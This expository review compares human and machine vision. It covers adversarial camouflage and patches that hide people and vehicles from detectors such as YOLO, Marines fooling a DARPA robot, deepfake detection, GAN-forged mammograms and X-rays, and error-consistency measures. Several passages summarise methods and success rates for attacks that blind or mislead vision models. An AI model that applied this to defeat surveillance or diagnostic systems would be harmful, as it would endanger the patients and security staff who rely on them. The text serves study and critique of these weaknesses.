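Chen and Soydaner's system makes seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one, one with stronger contrast and one with only the edges. It compares them with the same seven versions of known words and symbols, and learns which versions to rely on for each picture. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on harmful and harmless pictures, was 93.2%, compared with 79.5% for a similar system that used only the original picture and at most about 60% for fixed filters. The system relied more on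 the blurred version when the hidden message was faint.

These results suggest that many failures on hidden pictures occur because the models had to answer from a single version of the image, whereas a person can squint or step back without being told to. The system is also limited because it identifies a hidden message by matching it to a list of known ones.

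## Camouflage and patterns that hide objects from detectors

A soldier in a forest can hide from people by wearing forest colours. A bright printed pattern would make the soldier easy for people to see, but it might stop surveillance software from detecting anyone.

Such software usually relies on an object detector, a model that locates and names the objects in a picture. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides the picture into a grid and draws boxes around possible objects. It gives each box a confidence score, such as 0.9 for "person", and reports only the boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5. Anything that keeps the score below the threshold hides the object from the detector, even if it is in plain view.

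### Two ways to hide

Ordinary camouflage reduces the contrast between an object and its background. It is designed to fool human eyes, but detectors also need some contrast to find an object. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) note in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* that movement undoes much of the effect for both people and software. Some military paint, such as the "dazzle" schemes of the First World War described in an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, was therefore also meant to make it harder for submarine crews to judge which way a ship was pointing.

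An adversarial pattern exploits what a detector has learned. Designers compute it in much the same way as the faint pixel changes that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, but a printed pattern must also work when photographed in changing light. Cameras don't pick up very faint changes, so printed patterns use strong ones, often confined to a patch. Den Hollander and colleagues (2020) at TNO, a Dutch research organization, applied patches to large military assets in aerial images. A patch covering a small part of an object could prevent detection of the whole object, which ordinary camouflage can't do because a person would see the uncovered part.

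People can often see these patches easily, but an attacker who can alter the video itself can make a less visible change. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) tested this in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They computed a single pattern from footage of vehicles 1.5 kilometres away, then laid it over footage of vehicles at distances from 1 to 4.5 kilometres, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. At the other distances, the pattern typically cut the detector's average precision, a score that penalizes both missed objects and false detections, by more than 95%.

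This attack requires access to the detector's inner workings and the camera's output. It does not hide the vehicle from a person watching the screen. The researchers judged the pattern's visibility by looking at it themselves.

### Using a detector to grade camouflage

Armies usually test camouflage by timing how long people take to find a hidden target, which requires many people and trials. Van der Burg and colleagues proposed using a detector's confidence as an easier measure, and checked it against human performance.

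They inserted a picture of a man into photographs of a sandy, bushy landscape and of Amsterdam. His suit was either a plain colour or an irregular pattern, in colours taken from one scene or the other. The detector was YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast version of YOLO. Six people, including two of the researchers, viewed 64 of the pictures four times each and did two tasks:

- They pressed a key as soon as they found the man.
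- They then looked far to one side and moved their gaze slowly towards him until they could identify him as a person. The more conspicuous he was, the farther away they could still be looking.

When the detector's confidence was higher, people found the man faster (a correlation of −0.65) and could identify him from farther to the side (0.76). Matching colours made him harder to find for both people and the detector. The detector's average confidence was 0.63 when the suit matched the scene and 0.77 when it didn't. In the sandy landscape, people took 883 milliseconds to find him in matching colours and 671 in the city colours. The difference was smaller in Amsterdam, where they took 935 milliseconds when the colours matched and 860 when they didn't.

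Distance may explain some of the agreement. The researchers placed the man at 16 positions and drew him smaller when he was farther away, which makes him harder to find in any suit. The correlations could therefore overstate how well the detector ranks two suits worn at the same position.

The evidence from a real forest is weaker. The researchers filmed a soldier in Dutch woodland uniform and showed people 14 frames. The detector's confidence correlated with conspicuity (0.58), but its correlation with search time (−0.30) wasn't significant. In every frame, people took well under a second on average to find the soldier, so the search times could not vary much.

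People and the detector differed most clearly at close range. In the city scene, one man wore a suit patterned in the colours of the sandy landscape, with dark, high-contrast patches. The detector was less confident in detecting him when he was near than when he was far away. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the patches hid the shape of his arms and legs, and that this effect disappeared with distance. People can recognize a person from a few visible parts, so the suit didn't fool them in this way. The detector also missed the soldier in the forest film when he squatted.

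An army that chose its uniforms by confidence score alone might therefore pick a pattern that works on this detector but much less well on people. Duijnhouwer (2026), in the design thesis *Hiding in Plain Parameters*, also warns that computer-vision tests of camouflage may not reflect human perception. One safeguard is to search for patterns with the detector and then test the results on people. A TNO project did this, according to an abstract from SPIE, an optics and photonics society. Its software used YOLO to find the best colours for a soldier's clothing, and the researchers then validated the results with human observers. The best colours depended on whether the software optimized them for one spot or for the whole scene.

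### Somersaults and a cardboard box

A person can also evade a detector without any special pattern. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes a case involving a robot that the US military research agency DARPA was developing to detect people approaching a squad. According to passages quoted in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines walked around in front of the robot for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch it without being detected.

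Business Insider, which also draws on the book, adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind fir branches. Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said that none of the eight Marines was detected.

According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect people walking and had not been trained on people somersaulting or hiding in boxes. The book calls this distributional shift, which occurs when a model receives data unlike its training data. Scharre adds, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that a human would easily have seen through the tricks.

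The box worked by covering the walking human shape that the system had learned to find. It didn't match the road, as camouflage would, and nobody had computed its appearance to fool the detector, as they would for an adversarial pattern. A human guard wouldn't see the human shape either, but would wonder why a box was moving and why giggling was coming from inside it.

The story is one official's recollection, and it doesn't include the figures needed to judge the system, such as its false alarm rate or how often it detected people who walked normally. No human guards faced the same tricks for comparison. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do by 2023. Scharre also expects AI to make hiding harder for armies overall, "placing a premium on camouflage, deception, and decoys", according to an excerpt from the book titled *Hyperwar*.

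### Patterns that look natural

A conspicuous patch may fool the software but alert a person nearby. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tried to avoid this by making adversarial patterns look like something ordinary, such as stains on a traffic sign, wood grain or a logo on a shirt. They targeted an image classifier rather than a detector.

In one study, 130 people were asked online whether altered pictures looked "natural and realistic", and they gave 1,953 judgments. They saw one picture at a time, and every picture had already fooled the classifier.

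| Kind of alteration | Judged natural and realistic |
|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 19.0% |
| Small pixel changes (up to 16/255) | 77.3% |
| Natural-style pattern | 80.7% |

The natural-style patterns scored far better than the patches and about as well as the small pixel changes, although there was no fixed limit on how much the patterns altered the pixels. The study didn't include unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show how close 80.7% is to a genuine picture's score.

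The ratings also come from digital pictures, while the natural styles matter most in print. When Duan and colleagues printed the patterns and photographed them, the small pixel changes no longer fooled the classifier. To make it classify a picture of wood as a street sign, they had to raise the limit on pixel changes to 128/255, which made the pattern plainly visible. Even that limit was too low to fool the classifier when the pattern was on a shirt.

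An altered object can look natural and still be easy to see. A driver may think the stains on a stop sign are ordinary and still notice the sign. Duan and colleagues' ratings measure how suspicious the pictures looked; the study never asked anyone to search for a hidden object. Some attacks only need to avoid suspicion. In one of the study's examples, flowers added to the background made the classifier label a spaniel a "bearskin", a tall fur hat. A person sees the dog immediately and has no reason to suspect the flowers.

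Camouflage for a soldier or vehicle has to work against different backgrounds. A pattern that looks natural on a city wall may stand out in snow, and the background changes as the soldier or vehicle moves.

### Trying to fool eyes and detectors together

Restricting an adversarial pattern to the colours of military camouflage netting can help hide an object from people as well as detectors. Patterns in the colours of NATO netting can still prevent detection, lower a detector's confidence or make it report many false objects. The muted colours make the patterns less noticeable to people, who may still notice the object's outline or an unusual texture.

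Another way is to start with ordinary camouflage and alter it to mislead a detector. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, using simulated people in three simulated landscapes. They first coloured the figure to match the scene, then adjusted the colouring to lower the confidence of the YOLOv3 detector, with a penalty for straying too far from the original camouflage.

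In the table, the percentage is the share of pictures in which YOLOv3 correctly detected the person. The number in brackets is the average squared difference in pixel values between the person and the scene, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Scene | No camouflage | Matched to the scene | Matched, then altered to fool the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter valley | 100% (858) | 72.6% (252) | 25.4% (327) |
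| Forest | 100% (729) | 68.8% (169) | 23.8% (299) |
| Desert | 100% (1,377) | 29.8% (118) | 10.0% (525) |

Matching the scene alone defeated the detector in 70% of the desert pictures, which supports the TNO finding that ordinary camouflage also works on software. The second step hid the person from the detector much more often, but made the match to the scene worse every time. Sun, Yao and colleagues say this step doesn't impair naturalness, yet in the desert it more than quadrupled the difference between the person and the background. Even so, the altered figures matched the scene better than figures with no camouflage.

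They also tested Duan and colleagues' natural-style method in the same scenes. In the forest, its pattern differed more from the background than the uncamouflaged person did (881 versus 729). By this measure, a pattern designed to look natural on its own made the person slightly easier to see.

These measurements don't show whether people would overlook the person, because no human observers took part. The pixel difference is a crude substitute for them because it averages over the person's whole figure, so one bright stripe could catch someone's eye while hardly changing the score. Researchers have proposed measures closer to human vision. One, described in a collection of abstracts from SPIE, compares each part of a picture with its surroundings in colour, brightness and texture, since much of the visual system also responds to such local differences. Its predictions would still need to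 be checked against human observers.

A more recent attempt, *HE-DMDeception* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers a whole vehicle in camouflage altered to mislead detectors. In simulated tests, correct detections fell from 82–89% to 20–25% on three older detectors. On two newer ones, they fell from 100% to 50% (YOLOv8) and 55% (RT-DETR). The best earlier method in the comparison had reduced correct detections by the newer detectors to about 65%.

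Zhang and colleagues report that the altered camouflage still looked like the original, but they didn't test this on people or give a numerical score for appearance. A pattern that looks like the original camouflage could still stand out from the scene. Their patterns imitated snow, forest, desert, sand and grassland, while the test pictures came from a simulator designed for urban driving. They plan small physical tests with printed patterns, and acknowledge that the method works poorly against detectors it wasn't designed for.

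Both studies therefore show an effect on detectors in simulation, but neither tests the claim about human eyes. The trade-off may also be worse than it appears from their numbers, because an optimizer may lower a pixel score in ways that don't help hide the object from people.

### Distance, angle and the choice of detector

Many tests of adversarial camouflage use edited photographs that show the pattern directly from the front. *Evaluation of dual attribute adversarial camouflage and counter-AI reconnaissance methods* (2023) proposes mapping all the distances and viewing angles at which a pattern still works. It rates the camouflage by the size and shape of that area and by how conspicuous the pattern is to people. A pattern that works perfectly from the front may work only within a very small area, and a single success rate would not show this.

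Distance usually helps ordinary camouflage, because a smaller figure gives both people and detectors less information. But an adversarial pattern can lose its effect at a distance if the camera no longer picks up its details. Patterns on solid objects also have to work from different viewing angles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) explains that the changes that would mislead a detector from one side can conflict with those needed from another, so the computed pattern has to be a compromise. A ship would also need the pattern on its upper surfaces, since satellites and drones view it from above.

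A person hiding from a detector seldom knows which one is in use. Sun, Yao and colleagues computed their pattern to fool YOLOv3. In the winter valley, YOLOv5 detected the person wearing it in only 6.8% of pictures, but Faster R-CNN, another detector, did so in 58.2%. In *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage patterns for counter-AI reconnaissance*, Hübner and Schwegmann (2024) describe initial tests of patterns meant to confuse several networks without weakening the camouflage against people. Ordinary camouflage avoids much of this problem because people's eyes differ much less from one another than detectors do.

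## Generated faces and altered medical scans

Unlike a photo of a camouflaged soldier, a generated portrait shows a person who never existed. An altered medical scan shows a real patient, but someone may have added or removed a tumour.

### Traces that software finds and people miss

Most of the faces and scans in the older experiments came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, starts from random pixels and produces faces. Scientific American compares it to a student working through rough drafts. The other network, the discriminator, has trained on photographs of real people and scores each generated face. The generator uses the scores to improve until the discriminator can no longer distinguish its faces from real ones.

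The finished faces still differ from photographs in ways the discriminator missed. A generator typically builds a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers several times, and each enlargement can leave a faint, regular pattern in the pixels. Researchers call this pattern a fingerprint because it differs between generators. It's usually too weak for people to see, but software can measure it. The Fourier transform, for example, breaks a picture down into waves, from broad changes in brightness to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and measures the strength of each. In generated pictures, the finest waves are often stronger or weaker than in photographs.

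A detector is a model trained on real and fake images, and it learns whatever separates the two groups. That may be the traces one generator leaves, or something incidental, such as how the fakes were compressed. The detector may therefore miss fakes from a new generator that leaves different traces. It may also flag a genuine video that shares an incidental feature with the fakes it trained on. The military robot that missed somersaulting Marines similarly relied on features specific to its training data.

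### Students against detectors

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that detectors did better than people at telling real faces from fake ones in still images, but people did better on videos. The 2,203 students who judged still faces were right 49% of the time and tended to call the faces real. A convolutional network correctly classified 97% of the real faces and 97% of the fake ones. A second detector, which relied on the strength of the spatial frequencies in each picture, was right 79% of the time.

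The researchers also measured the students' analytical thinking, mood and internet skills, but none predicted how well they did on the still faces. Individual students' AUC scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92, and guessing would give a score of 0.5.

In the video test, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them fake. The clips came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a large collection made for a contest between detectors. The students correctly identified 75% of the real videos and 50% of the fakes, for an overall accuracy of 63%. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.67, compared with roughly zero for the still faces, though the students still leaned towards "real". Those who did better on a test of analytical thinking were slightly better at telling the videos apart.

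The detector FaceForensics flagged most of the real videos as well as most of the fake ones, and was right only 49% of the time. A second video detector scored 39%.

### Why the result reversed

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that movement gives people cues that detectors use less well. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the stills and videos differed in other ways too. The still faces were entirely invented, while the fake videos were altered recordings of real people, mostly with swapped faces. The researchers discarded generated stills with visible flaws such as warping, which removed clues that people could have used but left the fingerprints that software could use. Their criteria for choosing videos covered lighting, sound and the speaker's position, but not flaws in the fake face. The two groups of students also used different rating scales.

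Movement isn't enough to make fakes easy to spot. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, had people judge 120 DFDC videos. The survey *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023) reports that participants were right about 72.1% of the videos in the easier categories but only 24.5% of the difficult ones. Both groups of videos had movement, so the quality of the fakes must have made the difference.

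Newer fake videos are harder for people to detect. In *DF26* (2026), people judged silent five-second clips from three collections. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two related collections, but only 52.6% in the new one. They also called 24% of the new collection's real videos fake, so they were more than twice as likely to say "fake" when a video was fake. *DF26* describes their performance on the new collection as "barely above chance", which is therefore too pessimistic. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.77, compared with about 1.35 for the collection they found easiest.

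Movement also doesn't explain why the detectors did badly. FaceForensics assesses faces in individual frames, but so does the model that won the DFDC contest, and that model did well on DFDC videos. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 50 of them. The model classified about 80% correctly, while people recruited for the study were right 66% of the time.

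The winning model had trained on other DFDC videos. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues left out detectors with that advantage because they wanted to test how detectors handle unfamiliar material. But they chose their still-image detectors because earlier work had shown that these could find the traces of GANs, and a GAN called StyleGAN2 had produced the still faces. The detectors were therefore much better suited to the stills than to the videos.

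A larger comparison also suggests that the detectors fail mainly because of their training. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) trained 32 detector designs on each of three collections, which gave them 95 working detectors. They tested these and 200 people on two sets of videos. One set came from DF40, a standard collection, and about a third of the detectors had been trained on DF40's training videos. For the other set, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a cupboard, and the researchers swapped their faces using public software.

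| Test | People's accuracy | Detectors' accuracy | Had the detectors trained on the same collection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, still faces | 49% | 97% and 79% | No, but they suited this type of generator |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, DFDC videos | 63% | 49% and 39% | No |
| Groh and colleagues, DFDC videos | 66% to 72% | 80% | Yes |
| Postiglione and colleagues, DF40 videos | 74% | 61% on average | About a third of them |
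| Postiglione and colleagues, home videos | 78% | 54% on average | No |

The detectors' scores varied widely on DF40, but nearly all were close to 50% on the home videos. Postiglione and colleagues also found that detectors did better on videos with little noise and certain colour statistics, while these properties affected people's performance much less. This is consistent with the detectors having learned faint traces that a phone camera in a dim room can hide.

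Even on familiar material, the contest winner scored only 65% across the full set of 4,000 DFDC test videos, so the 50 videos Groh's team drew at random happened to be easier for it than the set as a whole. At 65%, it would have been about as accurate as the recruited participants were on those 50.

The reversal therefore comes largely from the detectors' training and, for people, from the quality of the fakes. Movement may still help people. To find out, researchers would have to show the same fakes to some people as single frames and to others as clips.

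### Crowds and wrong predictions

Groh and colleagues ran their main experiment on a public website, with 304 recruited participants and 9,188 visitors who found the site on their own. After each video, people used a slider to rate their confidence that it was fake or real. Visitors were right 69% of the time, or 72% if they watched at least ten videos. Only 13% of the recruited participants did better than the model.

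Averaging everyone's answers to each video gave much better results. The recruited participants' average was on the correct side for 76% of videos. The visitors' average was on the correct side for 80%, the same as the model. Among visitors who watched at least ten videos, the average was right for 86%, but these people chose to keep going, so they may have been more interested or more skilled than most.

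After answering, participants saw the model's estimate of the probability that the video was fake, and could change their answers. This raised the recruited participants' accuracy from 66% to 73%. Accuracy improved on the 40 videos that the model had judged correctly, but fell slightly on the other ten, where the model was wrong or undecided.

People's accuracy fell more when the model was confidently wrong. The researchers also showed fake videos of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un and the Russian president Vladimir Putin, which the model rated as only 2% and 8% likely to be fake. Before seeing those figures, people correctly identified the Kim video 56% of the time and the Putin video 70% of the time. Afterwards, their accuracy fell to 34% and 55%. Participants had good reasons to doubt the videos, such as the two leaders speaking English, but many deferred to the model. Groh and colleagues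 suggest that the model failed because it had learned to detect swapped faces, while these fakes altered the speaker's lips.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers turned videos upside down, split the faces horizontally and shifted the halves, or covered the eyes with a black bar. Each change lowered the recruited participants' accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, a substantial loss because they had scored only about 16 points above chance. The model's accuracy fell 12 points on upside-down videos, but the other two changes had no clear effect on it. People seem to rely partly on the brain's specialized processing of faces, which works best when a face is upright and whole.

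If so, people with exceptional face memory might be better at spotting fakes, although they still couldn't see a fingerprint too faint for the human eye. Postiglione and colleagues cite earlier research in which skill at recognizing faces predicted success better than broad characteristics such as age. They didn't measure face memory in their own participants, whose age, gender, previous experience with deepfakes and confidence beforehand barely predicted their accuracy.

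Knowing the person may not help much with still pictures either. The paper *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that the problem extends to faces viewers already know. People who doubted the Kim and Putin videos could also consider the speaker's words and delivery, which a portrait doesn't show.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

A forged scan can mislead diagnostic software without looking strange to a doctor. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect breast cancer using mammograms from 1,284 women. They then trained one generator to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and another to remove those signs from mammograms of patients with cancer.

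The diagnostic model had correctly classified 363 of the 438 original test images. The alterations reversed its answer on 251 of those 363, or 69.1%. Removing cancer worked better than adding it:

- Of the 44 cancers that the model had detected, it missed 42 (95.5%) after the alteration.
- Of the 319 healthy images that it had classified correctly, it reported cancer in 209 (65.5%) after the alteration.

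These errors differ from calling a panda a gibbon. If a generator has really erased the visible signs of a tumour, "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of the picture, though the patient still has cancer. At the higher of the two resolutions tested, the forged signs were easier for the model to read than the real ones. Its AUC for separating cancer from healthy tissue was 0.82 on the originals and 0.94 on the forgeries, counting the forger's intended answer as correct. At the lower resolution, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.79, respectively.

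Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast-imaging radiologists to label each of 436 images, half of which were fake, as real, fake or uncertain. The radiologists next trained on 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, with no further explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Fakes caught before training | Fakes caught after | Real images accepted before | Real images accepted after |
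|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues consider the training promising, especially for experienced readers, but the table only weakly supports this. Radiologist 2 mainly became more suspicious after training, catching more fakes but also rejecting more real images. Radiologist 5 got worse at catching fakes. Only radiologist 3's overall accuracy rose, from 67% to 75%.

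The researchers argue that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms to catch more forgeries. Whether they could depends on how rare forgeries are. Radiologist 4, the best of the five, caught 71% of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 6% of the real images. If one scan in 1,000 were forged, this radiologist would reject more than 80 real scans for every forgery caught.

The radiologists in the experiment didn't have to give a diagnosis, so the results don't show how often the forgeries would have changed a patient's treatment. A radiologist in a hospital would also have earlier scans and clinical notes to compare. Zhou and colleagues point out that such records can expose a scan that someone has replaced entirely. A small change to a patient's own scan is harder to catch this way.

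Telling doctors exactly what to look for may work better than showing them examples. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, Higaki, Kawada and colleagues (2022) tested how well nine cardiologists could tell real heart scans from generated ones. Their average score was 61.1% at first and 80.0% six months later, after they had learned that the colours in the generated scans were slightly blurred. Each cardiologist judged only ten images per test, and no comparison group repeated the test without the clue.

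Such a clue helps only while generators keep making the same mistake. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, clinicians recognized almost all the pictures made by a GAN called CycleGAN as generated. The study also tested a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Clinicians mistook more than three-quarters of its pictures for real images or edited real ones.

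### Generated X-rays

Radiologists can sometimes recognize entirely generated chest X-rays, but they miss many. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) gave five radiologists 48 real X-rays and 55 made by a GAN. The radiologists were right 66.2% of the time. They caught more than half of the fakes (the paper gives 53.5% in one place and 57.8% in another).

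Myong and colleagues say this is not significantly better than random guessing. As with *DF26*, the share of fakes caught means little by itself. The radiologists called at most about a quarter of the real X-rays fake, so they weren't simply guessing. The images were only 256 pixels square and cropped to the lungs, which may have hidden flaws that a full-size X-ray would show.

The same radiologists diagnosed the generated X-rays more accurately than the real ones (73.7% versus 58.6%). The difference was greatest for an enlarged heart, which they identified in 83.5% of the generated images and 48.3% of the real ones. The generator apparently drew this condition more clearly than it usually appears in patients.

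In 2026, a team led by Mickael Tordjman tested radiologists and vision-language models on the same generated X-rays. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the study, which used 264 X-rays, half of them generated, and 17 radiologists from six countries. There were two sets of images. One included X-rays of various body parts made with ChatGPT, and the other included chest X-rays from RoentGen, a diffusion model built to generate them.

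Hall (2026) reports in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* that 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of images without knowing that any were fake. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven mentioned generated images. Once they knew, they could tell the ChatGPT images from real ones 75% of the time on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and muscles did better than the others.

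*Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, in the urgent-care journal JUCM, gives scores on the ChatGPT set of 85% for GPT-4o, 83% for GPT-5, 59% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o beat the average radiologist on this set. The two best models come from OpenAI, and GPT-4o had generated the fakes, so familiarity with the generator might have helped them. The study can't separate this from general ability. On the RoentGen images, the models scored between 52% and 89%, and the radiologists between 62% and 78%. The weakest model on each set did little better than guessing. All four models have since been superseded.

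Tordjman says the fakes often look "too perfect". Their bones are too smooth, their spines too straight and their lungs too symmetrical, and fractures look unusually clean.

A forger can avoid some of these flaws by starting from a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two recent general-purpose generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to make 1,280 X-rays showing diseases such as pneumonia. They gave the generator a written description for every image and, for half of them, also a healthy person's X-ray to modify.

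Four radiologists judged these together with 320 real X-rays, without knowing how many were fake. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. The hardest to catch were those that OpenAI's generator had made from a real X-ray, at 30.2%. The radiologists were wrong about 7.6% of the real images. They also seldom agreed about which of the modified X-rays were fake, so asking a second radiologist might not help determine whether an X-ray is real.

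Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the modified X-rays they had missed, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists detected more of them when they could compare the two images and knew that one was fake, but they would have neither advantage in ordinary work. The study didn't test detection software, so it doesn't show whether the generators left traces that a model could find.

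Because visual inspection misses so many forgeries, Tordjman's team recommends marking genuine scans when they are made. Their proposals include invisible watermarks and a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, that the system attaches as it captures the image. Any later change to the file would invalidate the signature, even if the altered scan looked convincing.

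## Whether people and models fail on the same images

In the deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues, the website visitors' averaged answer and the model's answer were each right on 80% of the 50 videos. Each was therefore wrong on ten, but the scores don't show whether these were the same ten videos. If they were, the crowd couldn't have corrected any of the model's mistakes, whereas with no overlap, at least one of them was right about each video.

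### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this overlap with error consistency, written κ (kappa). They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images on which they agree, and the expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if their errors were independent. Two accurate judges agree on most images because both are usually right, so the formula subtracts the expected agreement. κ is 1 when both judges fail on exactly the same images, 0 when their errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and negative when they overlap less than that.

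Suppose a person and a model judge the same 1,000 images, and the person gets 200 wrong and the model 100. If their errors are independent, the model also gets a tenth of the person's 200 errors wrong, so they share 20 errors. They are both right on 720 images, so the expected agreement is (720 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.74. If κ is 0.4 instead, the observed agreement is 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.844, and they share 72 errors.

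| Number of images | Independent errors (κ = 0) | κ = 0.4 | Greatest possible overlap (κ ≈ 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 772 | 800 |
| Only the person wrong | 180 | 128 | 100 |
| Only the model wrong | 80 | 28 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 72 | 100 |
| At least one right | 980 | 928 | 900 |

Any method that picks one of the two answers for each image will fail on the images in the bottom row, where both answers are wrong. The model alone gets 900 images right. Picking the right answer whenever there is one would add 80 correct answers if the errors are independent, but only 28 if κ is 0.4. A real method would add fewer, since it would sometimes pick the wrong answer when the other was right.

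In this example κ can't reach 1, because the person makes 100 more errors than the model and the model can't share those. Any difference in accuracy caps κ, and a large difference makes the cap very low. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) derives a simple interpretation of κ for two equally accurate judges. A κ of 0.4 is what would result if one judge copied the other's successes and failures on 40% of the images and judged the rest independently.

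### Early results on outlines and surfaces

Geirhos and colleagues first applied κ to line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. They compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks and counted the shape as the correct answer. On the cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. The networks had much more in common with one another, with a κ of 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with brain-inspired feedback connections. The researchers concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies.

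The figure of 0.07 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. People named the shape in about 78% of the cue-conflict images, and ResNet-50 in 18%. With accuracies that far apart, κ can't exceed about 0.12, even if the network succeeds only on images the person also gets right. Most of the gap between 0.07 and 0.33 could therefore come from the network's low accuracy on shapes.

### Noise and blur

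By 2021 the best models were accurate enough on distorted photographs to be compared more fairly with people. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including photographs with random noise or blur. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but people and models still failed on different images. According to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), κ between people and even the best of these models was about half that between two people.

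More accurate models made errors that were more like people's on blurred photographs, sketches, line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, but not on noisy photographs or the other 11 image sets.

The cap on κ may explain part of this difference. People were more accurate than the models on the blurred photographs, so a better model came closer to human accuracy and could reach a higher κ. On the noisy photographs, the best models were already more accurate than people, so further gains widened the difference in accuracy. Klein, Meven and colleagues warn that a model can seem less human-like only because it makes fewer mistakes than people.

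Another possible explanation for the low κ is that people and networks process an image alike at first, but people then reason about it or draw on memory. Klein and colleagues tested this by flashing images for 8.3 to 267 milliseconds. If this later processing causes the difference, cutting it short should make people's errors more like a network's. The researchers added noise and blur because the networks got at least 98% of the clear photographs right, which left too few errors to compare.

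κ between people and networks was about 0 at 8.3 milliseconds, when people were guessing. It then rose with viewing time and never exceeded 0.4. It didn't peak at short viewing times, as the late-processing explanation predicts, and from 17 milliseconds onwards people's errors overlapped more with one another's than with the networks'. The difference between people and networks therefore seems to arise early.

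The 17-millisecond result is not strong evidence by itself. People were right only about 40% of the time at that speed, so κ with a network that was right 85% of the time couldn't have exceeded about 0.21. The longer flashes avoid most of this problem but allow more time for late processing. The median response came 694 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and just pressing a highlighted button took 367 milliseconds. After also allowing for the time a signal needs to reach the brain's object-recognition areas, Klein and colleagues estimate that people had at most about 200 milliseconds for feedback.

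Longer viewing doesn't seem to remove the difference either. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people 2.5 seconds per image. The researchers invented six new distortions, because the web pictures used to train models already include plenty of noise and blur. One distortion rebuilt the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covered it with stickers. The best model did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and much better on the other three. κ between people and models still ranged from 0 to 0.4, depending on the model.

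### Which models fail most like people

Xu and colleagues reanalysed 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021 with 31 models. They first ranked the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and sorted them into four groups: negligible, mild, strong and so extreme that people were guessing. To rank the models, they averaged κ with a second measure, how often two judges choose the same wrong label when both are wrong, corrected for chance. They then divided each model's score by the score for two people compared with each other.

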